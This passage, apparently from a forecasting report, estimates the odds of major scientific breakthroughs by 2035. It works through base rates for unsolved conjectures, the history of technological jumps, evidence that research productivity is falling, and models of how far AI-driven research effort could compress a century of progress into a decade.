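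If a field has gone thirty years without a particular kind of breakthrough, the chance of one in the next ten is 1 − 30/40, or 25 per cent. This method adds one virtual event to the record. The record for the Millennium problems covers 153 problem-years and contains one solution, so the virtual event doubles the count to two. Six problems over the next five years add 30 problem-years, which makes the probability of at least one solution 1 − (153/183)², or 30 per cent. Over fifteen years it is 60 per cent. Without the virtual event, the figures would be 16 and 37 per cent.

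Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when success is expected to take a long time and the record is short. After one year of unsuccessful work on any problem, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of solving it in the next year, which is implausible for a problem like curing Alzheimer's disease.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a fuller method to deal with this. He asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2036, given only the effort people had put into it since 1956 and their lack of success so far. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial, gives 20 per cent. But it also implies that the founders of the field had a 50 per cent chance of success in their first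 year and a 91 per cent chance in their first ten. Because the rule starts out so optimistic, its estimate is still too high after 64 years of failure.

Davidson's version has four inputs: the date when serious effort began, the definition of a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and the number of virtual successes, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures:

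chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson's central choice was N = 300 and v = 1. After 64 failed years, the chance of success is 1/364 in the next year and about 4 per cent over the sixteen years to 2036. Because the first-trial probability is so low, the failures have hardly changed the estimate, and the answer depends mostly on N. Davidson considered any N from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, which lowers the sixteen-year chance from 9 per cent at N = 100 to 1.5 per cent at N = 1,000.

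He chose that range by comparing four reference classes: ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build, technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020, past inventions that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. The conjectures had the best data, with about a 1 in 170 chance of being proved each year, but he rated them the least informative because proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. Forecasters often face this trade-off, since the events that are easiest to count are seldom the most similar to the one they want to predict.

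The definition of a trial matters most for a field whose resources are growing. When Davidson counted each 1 per cent increase in cumulative AI research as a trial, his central estimate rose from 4 to 8 per cent. When he instead counted each 1 per cent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, it rose to 15 per cent, partly because he also gave weight to a later starting date. Both inputs were growing quickly, so each future year would contain many more trials than in his first calculation. His overall estimate, which combined the three approaches and allowed a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, was 8 per cent.

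### How long conjectures stay open

Davidson's figure for conjectures came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technology for evidence about the future of AI. Its researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the share still unsolved falls exponentially with a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a 0.6 per cent chance of a solution in any one year. On such a curve, a 200-year-old conjecture is as likely to be solved next year as a new one.

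To include the unsolved conjectures, the researchers used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use to account for patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the estimator calculates what fraction of the conjectures still under observation remained unsolved. It then multiplies these fractions together. A conjecture that is still open counts up to its current age and then drops out of the calculation.

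Leaving out unsolved problems can badly distort a base rate. In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had roughly a 50 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly find every solution that it can quickly check. They based their estimate on 18 problems, all of them solved. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 84 of them still open. They found a proof rate of about 1 per cent a year and put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41 per cent.

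That figure looks too high on their own model. At 1 per cent a year, a problem posed in 1971 has a 41 per cent chance of being solved in the 53 years to 2024. But by 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, so only the remaining twelve count. They give a chance of 11 per cent, or slightly more if the number of mathematicians keeps growing. The problem was still unsolved in 2024, but one outcome isn't enough to tell which estimate was better.

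| Reference class | Rate per problem | One of six within 5 years | By the end of 2035 | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium problems since they were posed | 0.14% a year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Wikipedia conjectures (Bergal) | 0.59% a year | 16% | 31% | 41% |
| Millennium problems since 2000 | 0.65% a year | 18% | 34% | 44% |
| Wikipedia conjectures (Hisano and Sornette) | 1% a year | 26% | 47% | 59% |

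All four rows start from mid-2025. The two Wikipedia studies support the count from 2000 more than the count from when the problems were posed, probably mainly because their lists include solved problems as well as unsolved ones. But Wikipedia's conjectures are on average less famous for their difficulty than the Millennium problems, so they should be easier, and their solution rates may be too high for this purpose.

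The lists have biases of their own. Bergal notes that people may remember an old conjecture more readily if somebody solved it, and that a conjecture may have become notable because it went unsolved for a long time. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many conjectures that lasted only a few years or decades are missing from the list. They also found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 per cent a year, close to the growth of world population. The rate per problem may therefore stay constant even as more mathematicians work on more problems. They concluded that the history was too unsteady, and the data too thin, for a meaningful forecast, and offered their 41 per cent only as a best guess.

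*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined 61 conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960 and found no significant trend in the time from statement to proof. This is weak evidence that the pace of progress was steady, because the measure covers only solved conjectures. If mathematicians became much better and cleared a backlog of century-old problems, the average time to proof would go up.

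### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Most technologies improve gradually, unlike conjectures, which are either open or solved, so the base rate for technologies is how often progress jumps far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts investigated this between 2015 and 2020. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the temperature at which materials lose all electrical resistance.

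The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new invention brings it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. They classed a jump as large if it was worth at least 100 years, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable.

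Ten events met both conditions, including the Pyramid of Djoser, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. About a third of the trends contained at least one large robust jump, and the average rate was 0.1 per cent per trend per year. At that rate, the chance of such a jump in any one trend is just under 1 per cent over the nine years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035. Across a hundred independent trends, the chance of at least one jump is 59 per cent.

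These rates are closer to an upper limit than to an average, because they come from a sample that AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes as heavily skewed towards jumps. The researchers wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and where they occur. They started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, which they gathered from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for steep graphs, and a reward offer.

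Several of the jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When it did, in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. A ballistic missile has to fly very fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. In both cases, someone who tracked the new technology separately from the record could have predicted the jump. The same may apply to AI in research, because a system that can complete only nine-tenths of a proof adds nothing to the count of solved problems. Steady improvement in such systems may therefore produce a sudden run of solutions.

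Jumps were much more common in individual product features, such as the size of ships, than in scientific measures or overall performance. Sixteen product features averaged two large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for the other trends. The importance of an advance was a poor predictor of whether it caused a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that the researchers could find, partly because treatment was already improving fast. Computer chess advanced so evenly that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out.

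The size of a jump also depends on the trend the forecaster expected. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But Royal Navy ships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

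### Counting major discoveries

Conjectures and technological records each cover only part of science, so several researchers have counted entries in histories of science instead. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the number in each period by world population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873 and falls by 2024 to the highest level reached in the Dark Ages. He concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit.

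Dividing by population accounts for much of that decline. Huebner's formula implies a little over twenty events a year in 1873, about 33 in 1950 and 23 in 2024. He wrote before 2024, so the fall after 1950 is partly extrapolation. For a forecast of how many discoveries will arrive by 2035, the number per year matters, and his formula puts it about as high in 2024 as in 1873, the supposed peak of his curve. The number per person indicates how hard discoveries are to make, but only roughly, because most of the world's population never had the chance to do research.

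The Kurzweil Library's *Entering a dark age of innovation* reports Ray Kurzweil's objection that the list of events was arbitrary. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a partial answer from Michael Woodley, who found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one book, though it could still come from a bias that both sets of historians share, such as a reluctance to call something important until its consequences are clear.

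Selection can also inflate the count of recent events. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and a later historian might keep only the first. Huebner argued that removing such entries would make the decline steeper. But editors can also undercount recent discoveries, because an obscure result from 2003 may turn out to have opened a field, and they can't include it until someone notices its importance.

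The number of Nobel Prizes is fixed by rule, so counting them is a poor way to measure how often breakthroughs happen, even if they seem to offer a stricter standard. The statutes allow each prize to honour at most two contributions, as *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) explains, and there were 53 physics prizes in the 53 years from 1972 to 2024. Counting discoveries by the year scientists made them does not help much, because the committee now takes so long to recognise them. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) found that about 60 per cent of physics prizes after 1985 went to work more than twenty years old, compared with 11 per cent before 1940. A count of prize-winning discoveries will therefore always seem to fall sharply in the latest two decades.

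Becattini and colleagues considered two explanations for the delay. Important discoveries may have become rarer, so the committee goes back to older ones, or they may have become so common that a queue has formed. They preferred the first, partly because if there were more important discoveries, more of them should have been on the scale of relativity. Their data can't distinguish between the two, since a fixed number of prizes would produce a growing delay either way.

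### When the past rate no longer applies

A base rate is a reliable guide to the future only if the process that produced the past events stays the same. The rates in this section come from human researchers working at human speed, but in mathematics AI has begun to do the work itself. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that many mathematicians were calling the latest results, including ten advances by an unreleased OpenAI model, a phase transition in what AI can do. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of problems posed by Paul Erdős, told the magazine that the models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

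The argument for dropping the old rate is strongest where AI changes the number of attempts. Counting breakthroughs per calendar year worked tolerably while the number of mathematicians grew by a few per cent a year, but it works poorly if a company can set thousands of AI agents to work on a problem in an afternoon. Rates of progress have also shifted in the past. In the AI Impacts data, fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. Similarly, in Kang and colleagues' study of citation networks, an index of knowledge grew in straight stretches, and the slope tended to change around major breakthroughs in a field.

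The argument for keeping the old rate is that a new one is very hard to estimate from its first few months. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said AI models are very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit". If AI solves the easiest problems first, its early rate will overstate the rate for the problems that remain. Tao also spoke of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Nobody can compute a success rate per attempt when laboratories publish only their successes.

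Forecasters don't have to choose between the two arguments outright. They can start from the old rate, give some probability to a much higher one and let the evidence decide. Suppose that in mid-2025 a forecaster gave a 90 per cent chance to the rate since 2000 and a 10 per cent chance to one ten times as high. The old rate implies a 5.7 per cent chance of at least one Millennium solution within eighteen months, and the higher rate implies 44 per cent. If a solution arrives in that time, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10 to 46 per cent:

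(0.10 × 0.44) / (0.10 × 0.44 + 0.90 × 0.057) = 0.46

Starting from Mayland's slower count gives 51 per cent. So although the choice of reference class changed the original forecast by a factor of four, it has little effect on how strongly the same event points to a change. The result depends far more on the initial 10 per cent, which is a judgement about AI that cannot be derived from counts of past solutions. Mayland's own forecast for 2030 was well above the base rate, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested that his company might be close to solving one of the problems.

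AI Impacts used a more cautious rule in its own measurements. Its researchers generally kept the old trend after one jump and started a new one after two in a row. This rule helps a forecaster avoid overreacting to a single lucky result, but it delays recognition of a real change.

Even a forecaster who is certain that the process has changed needs the old rate, because an acceleration factor has to multiply something. If AI makes solutions to the Millennium problems ten times as frequent, the chance of a solution in the five years from mid-2025 is 86 per cent when the old rate is counted from 2000, but only 35 per cent when it is counted from the dates the problems were first posed. How far to trust the past also depends on the field. AI can now take a mathematical problem all the way to a proof, but it has done little to shorten the clinical trials reflected in the historical rate of drug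 approvals.

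## Research effort, harder problems and the case for a century of progress in a decade

Past progress looks smooth partly because companies, universities and governments kept spending more on research. Research effort is the effective quantity of research work done, by people or by AI, and research productivity is the rate of progress divided by that effort. When effort grows as fast as productivity falls, the rate of progress stays constant, and a chart of the results doesn't show the rising effort behind them. In the boldest forecasts, AI increases research effort far faster than hiring people ever did.

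### What steady progress has cost

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this cost for several industries and for the American economy as a whole. They started from a simple identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

They measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so it also covers spending on laboratories and equipment. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by this number.

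The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 35 per cent growth a year. The industry kept up that pace from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end it needed more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of about 18, or 6.8 per cent a year.

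Similarly, American corn and soybean yields grew fairly steadily between 1969 and 2009, while the effort put into improving their seeds rose more than 20-fold.

Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress by new drugs and years of life saved. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort on drugs rose 9-fold, and the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell to about a fifth. It had fallen even further by 2007 and then partly recovered. For cancer, they compared the fall in deaths with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The productivity of cancer research had risen in the decade before 1985, however, so problems don't become harder at a fixed rate.

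For the whole economy, they measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital can't explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Research productivity fell by more than effort rose because growth also slowed. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, notes that a later study by the economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found falling research productivity. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews complementary evidence and reaches the same conclusion, with exceptions.

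One likely reason is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Huxiu's *科学"大减速* (2026) reports that researchers now spend nearly twenty years mastering earlier work and peak at close to forty, while their predecessors peaked in their twenties or thirties. If this explanation is right, AI could help a great deal, because a model can absorb a field's literature without years of study.

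The result also depends on how one measures progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of several million, so chip research became more than 100,000 times as productive if productivity is measured by the number of transistors each researcher added in a year. Either measure is acceptable, but a forecaster who uses percentages for the past has to use them for the future too. "A century of progress" then means a hundred years of growth at the old percentage rate.

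### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* that seemed to show the same decline in the scientific literature itself. They used the consolidation–disruption index, or CD index, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it. According to Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, the index counts a paper as disruptive if later work cites it without also citing the papers it built on. The formula is:

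CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. The counts usually cover the five years after publication. A paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2 scores (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Park, Leahey and Funk scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for disruptiveness. According to Huxiu's summary, average scores fell by 79 to 100 per cent, depending on the field, while the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same. That would fit the findings of Bloom and colleagues, since a constant number of breakthroughs from a growing number of researchers also means falling productivity.

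*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to database records with no references. If a record lists no references, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. These records became rarer as databases improved, which pulled the average down. A bug in plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1 from charts of the score distribution, but the averages still included them.

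A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. If properly recorded papers always average 0.05, and 10 per cent of the records from 1950 lack references and score 1, the average for that year is 0.145. If only 1 per cent of the records from 2010 lack references, that year's average is about 0.06. The measured average falls by 59 per cent even though the papers are no less disruptive.

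Holst and colleagues supported their explanation with three tests. When they removed every record that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. When they shuffled the citations at random but kept each paper's number of references, the average score still fell in nearly the same way. They also looked up the original documents for a random sample of the records without references, and found references in 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents.

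*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) raised a separate criticism. It showed that the index falls over time simply because researchers publish and cite more. A paper with fifty references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with five, so B and R tend to rise as reference lists grow.

Park and his co-authors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that their critics' data contained three times as many records without references as their own. They also said that the decline remained in the critics' statistical model and that nearly 100 studies had found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, includes an analysis of 463,000 physics papers that finds a decline from about 1960, using a variant of the index designed to resist changes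 in the number of references. Many of the nearly 100 studies use versions of the same index on overlapping databases, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Studies that compare the wording of documents or track how new firms displace old ones are better evidence, since missing references can't affect them.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critique now had a more cautious title, which said that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline, but VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still announced that almost all of the decline disappears after correction. The original team responded in *Reply to* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2026). According to INSEAD, Park's business school, they reran the analysis with the critics' own model and still found a large, statistically significant decline. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta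 Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but that there were signs of a possible compromise.

Even if Park's side is entirely right, the index might not measure disruption. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that it doesn't, because citation is a complex social practice. Authors cite for many reasons besides intellectual debt. A forecaster can therefore set the index aside. The evidence that research has become harder comes from chips, crops, drugs and economic growth, and does not depend on citations.

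### A model of effort and knowledge

Economists combine rising effort and falling productivity in one equation:

growth rate of A = a × S × A^(−b)

A is the level of knowledge, S is research effort, and a is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent b describes how fast problems get harder. With b = 0, the same effort always yields the same percentage growth. With b = 2, the same effort yields a quarter of the percentage growth once knowledge has doubled.

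Suppose, for illustration, that knowledge (A) grows by 2 per cent a year, effort grows by 4 per cent a year, and b is 2. A² then grows by about 4 per cent a year, which offsets the growth of effort and keeps progress steady.

To solve the equation, multiply both sides by b × A^b. The left side becomes the yearly increase in A^b and the right side becomes a × b × S, so A^b rises in proportion to the total effort spent. If today's knowledge and today's effort are both set to 1, then a = 0.02 and:

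A² = 1 + 0.04 × E

E is the total effort from now on, counted in years of work at today's level. Dividing the natural logarithm of A by 0.02 gives the years of progress at the old pace. In an ordinary decade, effort grows by 4 per cent a year and E is 12.3, which gives A² = 1.49 and, as expected, ten years of progress.

Now suppose that AI raises effort to ten times today's level and holds it there for ten years:

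E = 10 × 10 = 100

A² = 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 5, so A = 2.24

years of progress = ln(2.24) / 0.02 = 40

Ten times the research effort yields roughly four times the usual progress over a decade. Progress falls from 8.4 years' worth in the first year to 2.1 in the tenth, because by then researchers have used up many of the easier problems. To keep progress at ten times the usual rate, effort would have to start at 10 times today's level and reach 546 times by the end of the decade.

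A century in a decade requires knowledge to grow as much as it would in a hundred years at 2 per cent:

A = exp(0.02 × 100) = 7.39, so A² = 54.6

E = (54.6 − 1) / 0.04 = 1,340

Spread over ten years, that is an average of about 134 times today's effort.

The table shows how both answers change with b. It keeps growth before AI at 2 per cent a year, so a higher b also means that effort had to grow faster in the past.

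| b | Growth in effort that keeps progress steady | Progress from ten years at ten times today's effort | Average effort needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100 years | 10 times today's |
| 1 | 2% a year | 55 years | 32 times |
| 2 | 4% a year | 40 years | 134 times |
| 3 | 6% a year | 32 years | about 670 times |
| 5 | 10% a year | 24 years | about 22,000 times |

The research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade varies by three orders of magnitude depending on b. The gain from modest AI assistance, such as a tenfold increase in effort, is far less sensitive to b, so a forecaster can estimate it fairly well without knowing b.

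Values of b from different fields are not directly comparable, because the number of normal years of progress that a given effort yields depends on b multiplied by the field's normal growth rate. In a steadily advancing field, this product equals the yearly growth in effort that the field has needed. For chips, b is only 0.2, because effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year while chip density grew by 35 per cent. This low b does not by itself make chips easy to accelerate, since a normal year of progress is also 35 per cent. At 6.8 per cent, ten times the effort for ten years yields about 30 years of progress. At 5.1 per cent, the yearly fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, it yields 35 years, and a century in a decade takes about 320 times today's effort.

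### Amodei's compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He called the result the "compressed 21st century", as quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work many times faster than a person. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

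Amodei based his estimate on how major discoveries in biology are made, rather than on a production equation. He argued that a large part of progress in the field comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or cheap genome sequencing. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, and many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. He inferred from this that talent is scarce, and guessed that powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He did not expect a hundredfold increase, because experiments and clinical trials take time.

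With the illustrative inputs above, fifty years of progress in ten would need an average of 16 times today's research effort, and a hundred years in five would need 268 times. The effort AI would have to supply therefore differs by a factor of 17 between the two ends of Amodei's range. This comparison is rough because nobody knows whether biology has the same b as the economy.

The argument from tools also does not show whether useful discoveries would stay equally easy to find at ten times the pace. If scientists could have found gene editing earlier than they did, other tools may already be within reach today, and AI could find those quickly. That would be better evidence for a burst of discoveries than for a tenfold rate that lasts ten years.

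### MacAskill and Moorhouse on the intelligence explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, made the case for a century of technological progress in a decade. Their argument uses a production equation similar to the one above and rests on the growth of AI labour.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the models become about ten times as efficient to run each year. Together these allow 25 times as many AI workers of a given ability every year, an increase of 2,400 per cent. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster. This figure compares growth rates, not how much research AI and people do.

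According to their model, total research effort has to rise at least 600-fold over ten years, or nearly double every year. This agrees well with the average calculated above, 134 times today's effort. If effort starts at today's level and grows by 98 per cent a year, it reaches about 900 times that level after a decade and adds up to the same 1,340 years of present-day effort.

They expect much more than this minimum. In their conservative scenario, the companies can no longer build larger training runs and AI does not speed up its own development, but research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over a decade it grows by a factor of ten million, which they say would bring more than three hundred years of progress. The equation with b = 2 gives 310 years. In their aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up AI research, and effort grows by a factor of about a hundred trillion.

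With inputs this large, the value of b hardly affects the conclusion. If b is 5 instead of 2, the conservative scenario still brings 133 years of progress in a decade. So anyone who rejects the forecast because problems are getting harder also has to explain why research effort will not grow as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, or why so much of it will be ineffective.

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", MacAskill and Moorhouse start their ten years at parity, when AI does as much research-relevant cognitive work as all human researchers. In 2025 they considered parity likely within two decades and possible within a few years. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In December 2026 people still chose the problems and judged the evidence in most fields, so AI had not clearly reached parity.

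A forecast for 2035 depends heavily on when parity arrives. Suppose it arrives at the start of 2030 and effort then grows by 98 per cent a year, just enough to produce a century of progress in a decade. By the end of 2035, six years in, the world would have made only 37 years' worth of progress, because most of the effort comes late in the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year instead, the full century of progress is complete before the end of 2034.

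### The Genesis Mission's target

The American government has set a much lower target with an earlier starting date. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experimental facilities with AI. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, said it would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, or by November 2035. In June 2026 Darío Gil, who heads the effort, restated the aim for the country's entire research and development system, which spends a trillion dollars a year (Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026)).

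The target has no agreed measure. The Department of Energy's announcement applies it to science and engineering, while the department's *Genesis Mission* website applies it to research and innovation. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, applies it to scientific productivity. The Institute for Progress has urged Congress to require clarity about the mission's concrete goals. ArXiv submissions doubled in two years, so if productivity meant papers per dollar, scientists might reach the target quickly without making any more discoveries.

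More meaningful readings give different amounts of progress. Suppose again that human effort grows by 4 per cent a year and b is 2. If AI gradually doubles what each researcher can contribute, the country gets about 14 years of progress in ten years. If research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it has to double, AI must also compensate for problems becoming harder. AI then has to make each researcher about four times as effective by 2035 as today, and the country gets about 18 years of progress. Both results are far below a century, although doubling measured productivity would reverse a decline that has lasted since the 1930s.

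| Forecast or target | Amount of progress | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50–100 years of biology and medicine in 5–10 years | when powerful AI exists |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 100 years of technology in under 10 years | when AI research effort matches that of people |
| Genesis Mission | twice the research productivity within 10 years | November 2025 |

Only the Genesis Mission has a calendar deadline. The other two forecasts could be correct even if little unusual happens before 2035, provided the AI they describe arrives late.

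### Does AI labour count as research effort?

The calculations so far treat a unit of AI research as equal to a unit of human research. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make an equivalent contribution, so the two are equal by definition. But they estimate the growth of AI research effort from computing power and efficiency. Twenty-five times as many copies of a model provide 25 times the effort only if the additional copies contribute as much as the earlier ones.

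Counting AlphaFold's predictions overstates the research effort they represent, just as it overstates their value. Forethought notes that the predictions in some ways achieved what would have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. If the figure is three million, and one in a hundred of the world's roughly ten million researchers studied protein structures, AlphaFold would have done thirty years of the field's work almost at once. The field did not advance that far, because few laboratories needed most of those structures. Human researchers spend their time on the problems they consider most valuable, while an AI system that needs little effort per task can also do millions of tasks of little value.

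Additional researchers, whether people or machines, also duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this "stepping on toes" effect in their model. If progress depends on the square root of effort, so that four times the effort only doubles it, the same history of 2 per cent growth in knowledge and 4 per cent growth in effort implies b = 1. Ten times today's effort for ten years would then yield 24.5 years of progress instead of 40, and a century of progress in a decade would take about 1,000 times today's effort instead of 134.

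A constant discount on AI labour would matter much less. If AI effort were worth a hundredth as much as human effort, fivefold annual growth would make up the difference in just under three years. That delay could still push the effects past 2035, but it would not prevent them.

The forecast is more vulnerable if thinking has to be combined with inputs that AI does not multiply, such as laboratory staff, equipment and experiments. This is how Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort works, since it includes all research spending. A simple way to represent the combination is:

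S = (AI effort)^w × (other inputs)^(1 − w)

The weight w determines how much AI effort matters. If w is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in AI effort raises total effort only tenfold. The table uses the conservative scenario, in which AI effort grows fivefold a year. Its other assumptions are that the other inputs grow by 4 per cent a year and that b is 2.

| Weight of AI effort (w) | Years of progress in ten years |
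|---|---|
| 1 | 310 |
| 0.5 | 131 |
| 0.25 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 20 |

A century of progress in a decade is out of reach if w is below about 0.4. Nobody has measured w for AI, and it surely differs between fields such as mathematics and drug development. It may also fall as AI effort grows, because a bottleneck that AI cannot relieve limits progress more than this formula assumes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise the problem and allow for it by raising the required growth in effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which corresponds to w = 0.75 in the formula above. They defend such a small allowance by arguing that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations, and that people would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories. These are good reasons to expect w to be well above zero, but they don't establish that it is 0.75.

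Other estimates suggest a smaller gain. In Anthropic's highest scenario for statistics and computer science, AI takes over every non-physical step and research output rises to about 15 or 16 times its present level. If effective effort rose 15-fold and stayed there for ten years, the equation would give 49 years of progress. That is close to the bottom of Amodei's range, and the 15-fold figure comes from fields that need relatively little laboratory work.

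Huxiu argues that heavy use of AI could make science more conservative, because models trained on the existing literature are good at recombining known ideas but filter out the unorthodox ones that lead to breakthroughs. In 2026, AI found mathematical proofs that had eluded specialists for decades, which is strong evidence against a general limit of this kind. It is weaker evidence about fields where checking an unorthodox idea takes years of experiments.

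MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could produce a century of overall progress in a decade even if medicine stood still. For example, if a third of all fields advanced by 300 years and the rest by the usual ten, the average would be 107 years. But patients waiting for treatments in the slower fields would notice little difference, so a forecast for medicine should use the rate of progress in medicine itself.

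## Extending AI capability trends to 2035 and how the error grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their compressed century when AI does as much research as people do. To estimate when that will happen, many forecasters extend a trend in measured AI capability. In late 2026 they mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen steadily, but the period of fast growth in each covers only a few years, and a forecast to 2035 has to extend it by nine years.

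### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and machine-learning tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to the time a person needs:

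P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the 50 per cent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon at 80 per cent success is shorter, a quarter of H if β is 1.

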